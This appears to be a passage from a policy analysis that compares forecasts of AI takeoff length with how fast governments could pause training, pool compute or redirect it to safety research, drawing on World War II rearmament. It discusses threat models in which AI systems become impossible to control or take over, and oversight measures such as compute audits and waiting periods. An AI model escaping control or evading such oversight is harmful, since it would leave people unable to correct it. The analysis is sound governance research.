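| AI Futures Project, worked example | AI fully automates coding | AI outdoes top experts at nearly everything | 18 months |
| *AI 2027* at 65 percent of its pace | AI fully automates coding | Superintelligence | About 18 months |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | Progress is ten times as fast | About 17 months |
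| Davidson's simple model | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Possible AI takeover | 6 to 12 months |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI can replace human researchers | A century of technological progress | Under 10 years |
| Skeptics described by Cotra | Human-level AI | AI transforms the physical world | Very long |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless. Even the 17 and 18 months near the top match only by coincidence, because the GovAI period starts at a later milestone and ends when a certain speed is reached, rather than a level of ability.

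Forecasts of when takeoff will start can also change quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave median dates for fully automated coding that ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. The forecasters had just added training time to their model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given that less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. By November 10, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI would probably be able to take over AI research fully in 2027, a harder milestone than automated coding, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half. A government that had planned around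 the latest of the August dates would have lost more than two years of expected preparation time in three months.

### Comparing lead time with warning time

Warning time is the time between a signal that takeoff is near or under way and the point after which action comes too late. If $L$ is the lead time and $W$ the warning time, action can help only if

$$L < W$$

In the simplest case, the government notices takeoff on the first day and can still act usefully until the last. Eastern Aircraft's eight months to a first aircraft would then take up 44 percent of an 18-month takeoff, while a one-month handover of a data center, roughly what Colossus 1 needed, would take up 6 percent. For a six-month takeoff, the same lead times equal 133 and 17 percent of the time available. The aircraft would arrive two months too late, but the government would have five months to use the data center. A new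 American data center takes 24 months to begin operating, which is too long for either takeoff.

Officials would probably have less time to act than the full length of a takeoff. Suppose they recognize takeoff four months after it starts, and AI systems become impossible to control three months before it ends. An 18-month takeoff would then leave 11 months to act, which is enough for an eight-month project. A six-month takeoff would leave no time, because officials would recognize it a month after the systems became impossible to control.

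The warning might also come before takeoff starts, in which case $W$ could be longer than takeoff. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, which use new models for their own research before releasing them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standard reports on how much research AI does and how quickly the companies' methods improve. Without such reports, a government may learn that takeoff has begun only when a company launches a product.

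Officials can act on weaker evidence when the action is easier to undo. Returning a borrowed cluster is easy, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify borrowing one. A government can therefore reasonably start redirection earlier, which is an advantage in addition to its short lead time.

### Why a late month costs more

Percentages of the calendar treat every month as equal, but takeoff would be much faster at the end than at the start. In Gan's scenario, a given amount of compute produces research ten times as quickly by the end. Suppose the overall pace rises tenfold at a steady rate over 18 months. The share of all the progress that falls between month $a$ and month $b$ is then

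$$\frac{10^{b/18} - 10^{a/18}}{9}$$

| Lead time | Share of the calendar | Share of progress if it starts on the first day | Share of progress if it ends on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 2% | 13% |
| 8 months | 44% | 20% | 71% |

An eight-month project that started on the first day of takeoff would miss less AI progress than its length suggests, while one that started more than about six months in would miss more. Governments will probably start that late, because the clearest evidence of acceleration appears only after progress has sped up.

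Institutions also don't speed up just because technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. During the covid-19 pandemic, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the US Food and Drug Administration to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At the end of a takeoff like the one in the table, the same wait would cover progress that took more than nine months at the starting pace.

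### The four tasks, stage by stage

The table applies the seven stages of wartime lead time to the four tasks, assuming unclassified work on chips already installed in the United States. Bold type marks the slowest stage for each task. Entries marked "est." are judgments, used where no dated case fits or where the case covers only part of the range.

| Stage | Stop or slow training | First call on a model | Pool compute | Move compute to safety research |
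|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | **Weeks (est.) to 20 months (cars, 1940–42)** | Days to weeks (est.) | Weeks to months (est.) | Weeks to months (est.) |
| Legal order | 1 day (export directive, 2026) to months in court (est.) | **3 days (OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026) to 3 weeks (rated order)** | 1 week (computing consortium, 2020) to 5 months (antitrust agreement, 2020) | 2 to 3 weeks (rated order for cloud computing) |
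| Design transfer | Days for a full stop, months for a partial one (est.) | None | Months (est.) | 1 to 6 months (est.) |
| Tooling | Minutes to hours (est.) | 1 to 2 days (est.) | 3 days (Claude on AMD chips, 2026) to months (est.) | Hours to weeks (est.) |
| Staffing | Weeks to months, for auditors (est.) | Days (est.) | Days to months (est.) | Days for an existing team, months for a new one (est.) |
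| Supply | None | 1 to 2 days (est.) | 3 to 8 weeks (Colossus 1, 2026) | Hours (est.) |
| Full output | Same day (est.) | Days (est.) | **3 months for one training run, up to a year with trial runs (est.)** | **6 months to several years, until useful findings (est.)** |

Most of the table's entries are judgments, and some of the dated cases are only rough matches. The 2026 export directive, for example, didn't stop any training. The 20 months run from Roosevelt's call for more planes in May 1940 to the government's order in January 1942 to stop making cars. An American president who was already worried about AI could decide much faster.

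Tooling delayed many war plants, but it isn't the slowest stage for any of the four AI tasks, and AI may be shortening it further. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help. Training a new model efficiently on unfamiliar chips is harder than running a finished one, so the upper end of the tooling entry is still months.

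The decision is the slowest stage of a full pause. Priority access to a model requires little more than a valid order, unless the company fights it in court. The last two tasks depend mainly on the work that follows the handover. A safety team may get its chips quickly, but nobody can order it to have a good idea by a set date. If the work is classified, preparing a new site or getting security clearances for new staff could easily become the slowest stage, since either can take longer than some of the takeoffs in these estimates.

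### Quick actions with small effects

A company can slow down quickly when it wants to. In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capability research. It needed no court order or new contract to do either.

Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing what Anthropic could lose to its rivals and Lifland is estimating when dangerous systems will arrive.

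Anthropic's staff and models can keep improving the training method until the delayed training run starts in January. If better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, six weeks of progress reduces the compute needed for a given result by about 19 percent. That would shorten a three-month run by roughly 17 days, so the new model would be about 25 days late instead of 42. The company can also keep improving its existing models with post-training and using them for research.

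The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would spend each wait using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but neither wait would delay superintelligence that long.

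Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 12 weeks.

Other restrictions could have much larger effects without taking much longer to order. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough, and it measures the delay to a different milestone from Lifland's two to three days, but that is far from enough to explain the gap. The cap would reduce the experiments and AI labor behind every later model, while the six-week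 delay only postpones one training run. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

Changing what researchers work on might also matter more than delaying a run. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Nobody seems to have modeled the effect.

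### Rearmament before Pearl Harbor

American rearmament began well before the country entered the war. In 1938 Congress approved "educational orders," small contracts that paid companies to learn how to make weapons. Winchester received one the next year for 500 M1 rifles. British and French orders then paid for some expansion of American aircraft and engine plants. The large American program began in mid-1940, about a year and a half before Pearl Harbor.

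The new combat-plane factories, which took three years to get ready, still weren't finished when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. They were useful anyway because America's allies kept fighting and two oceans protected the country, so its enemies couldn't end the war within two years.

A safety project might have no such protection. If people lost control of an AI system in the tenth month of takeoff, a control method that arrived in the twelfth would probably be worthless. More of the preparation would have to happen before the emergency than in the 1940s.

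### What a government can do before a warning

Experts disagree about how much preparation a slowdown would need, partly because they mean different kinds of slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The employees want something that works across the whole frontier, and according to their statement, the tools for it don't yet exist. The AI Futures Project says the government could order companies to slow down today with very little setup, but it mainly has a crude national rule in mind.

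Much of the legal work can be done early. A government could sign standing contracts that give it a fixed number of chips within 24 hours of a request, at an agreed price, and that set out which customers or experiments would lose access. The companies would keep using the chips until then, so the standby fee should be far below a full year's rent. Officials could also negotiate an antitrust agreement early.

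Companies need to practice carrying out contracts like these. In a modern version of the educational order, the government might pay each large AI company to run a small safety project on 1,000 chips once a year, at a day's notice. The first drill would probably reveal missing passwords, incompatible software and managers who had never heard of the contract, and discovering these problems then would do much less harm than discovering them during takeoff.

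Security clearances are also worth arranging early. A reserve of a few hundred cleared researchers would be enough to start most classified projects, though officials would have to keep replacing members who changed jobs. A data center already approved for classified work could save more than a year in an emergency, but it would have to grow to keep its share of the industry's compute. If that compute doubled annually, a site that never expanded would have only a quarter of its original share after two years.

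Officials can draft rules well ahead of time, when the details are easier to settle than they would be in a crisis. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a detailed waiting period. A company would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

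Almost any order short of a complete shutdown would also require reliable records. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs such records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. Anthropic has made a start by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, according to Amodei. Of all these preparations, record-keeping probably brings the most benefit for the effort, because it shortens the lead time of later orders and could lengthen the warning time by letting officials see how much research AI is doing.

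A hypothetical example shows how much time advance preparation could save. Suppose a government needs two months to decide on a large safety program, one month to issue the orders, and four more to define the work and set up the records. A new team assembles during the first three of those four months. Research could then start only after seven months, so it could not start within six months of warning. If the contracts, definitions, records and team were already in place, only the two-month decision would remain, leaving about four months for research.

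Preparation can also shorten the decision, but only up to a point. Officials could agree in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half of a leading company's research with only high-level supervision, but they would need to set it fairly low. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for dangerous models to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. The weak effect of Anthropic's six-week delay suggests this worry is reasonable.

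A low trigger would also cause more false alarms, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except a favored one. The safest steps to automate are therefore easy to reverse and apply equally to all companies, such as extra reporting or moving 5 percent of each company's chips to safety research for a month. A long halt to frontier training would do much more harm if the alarm were false, so it should probably still require a new decision by elected officials, even though that decision could be the slowest part of the process.
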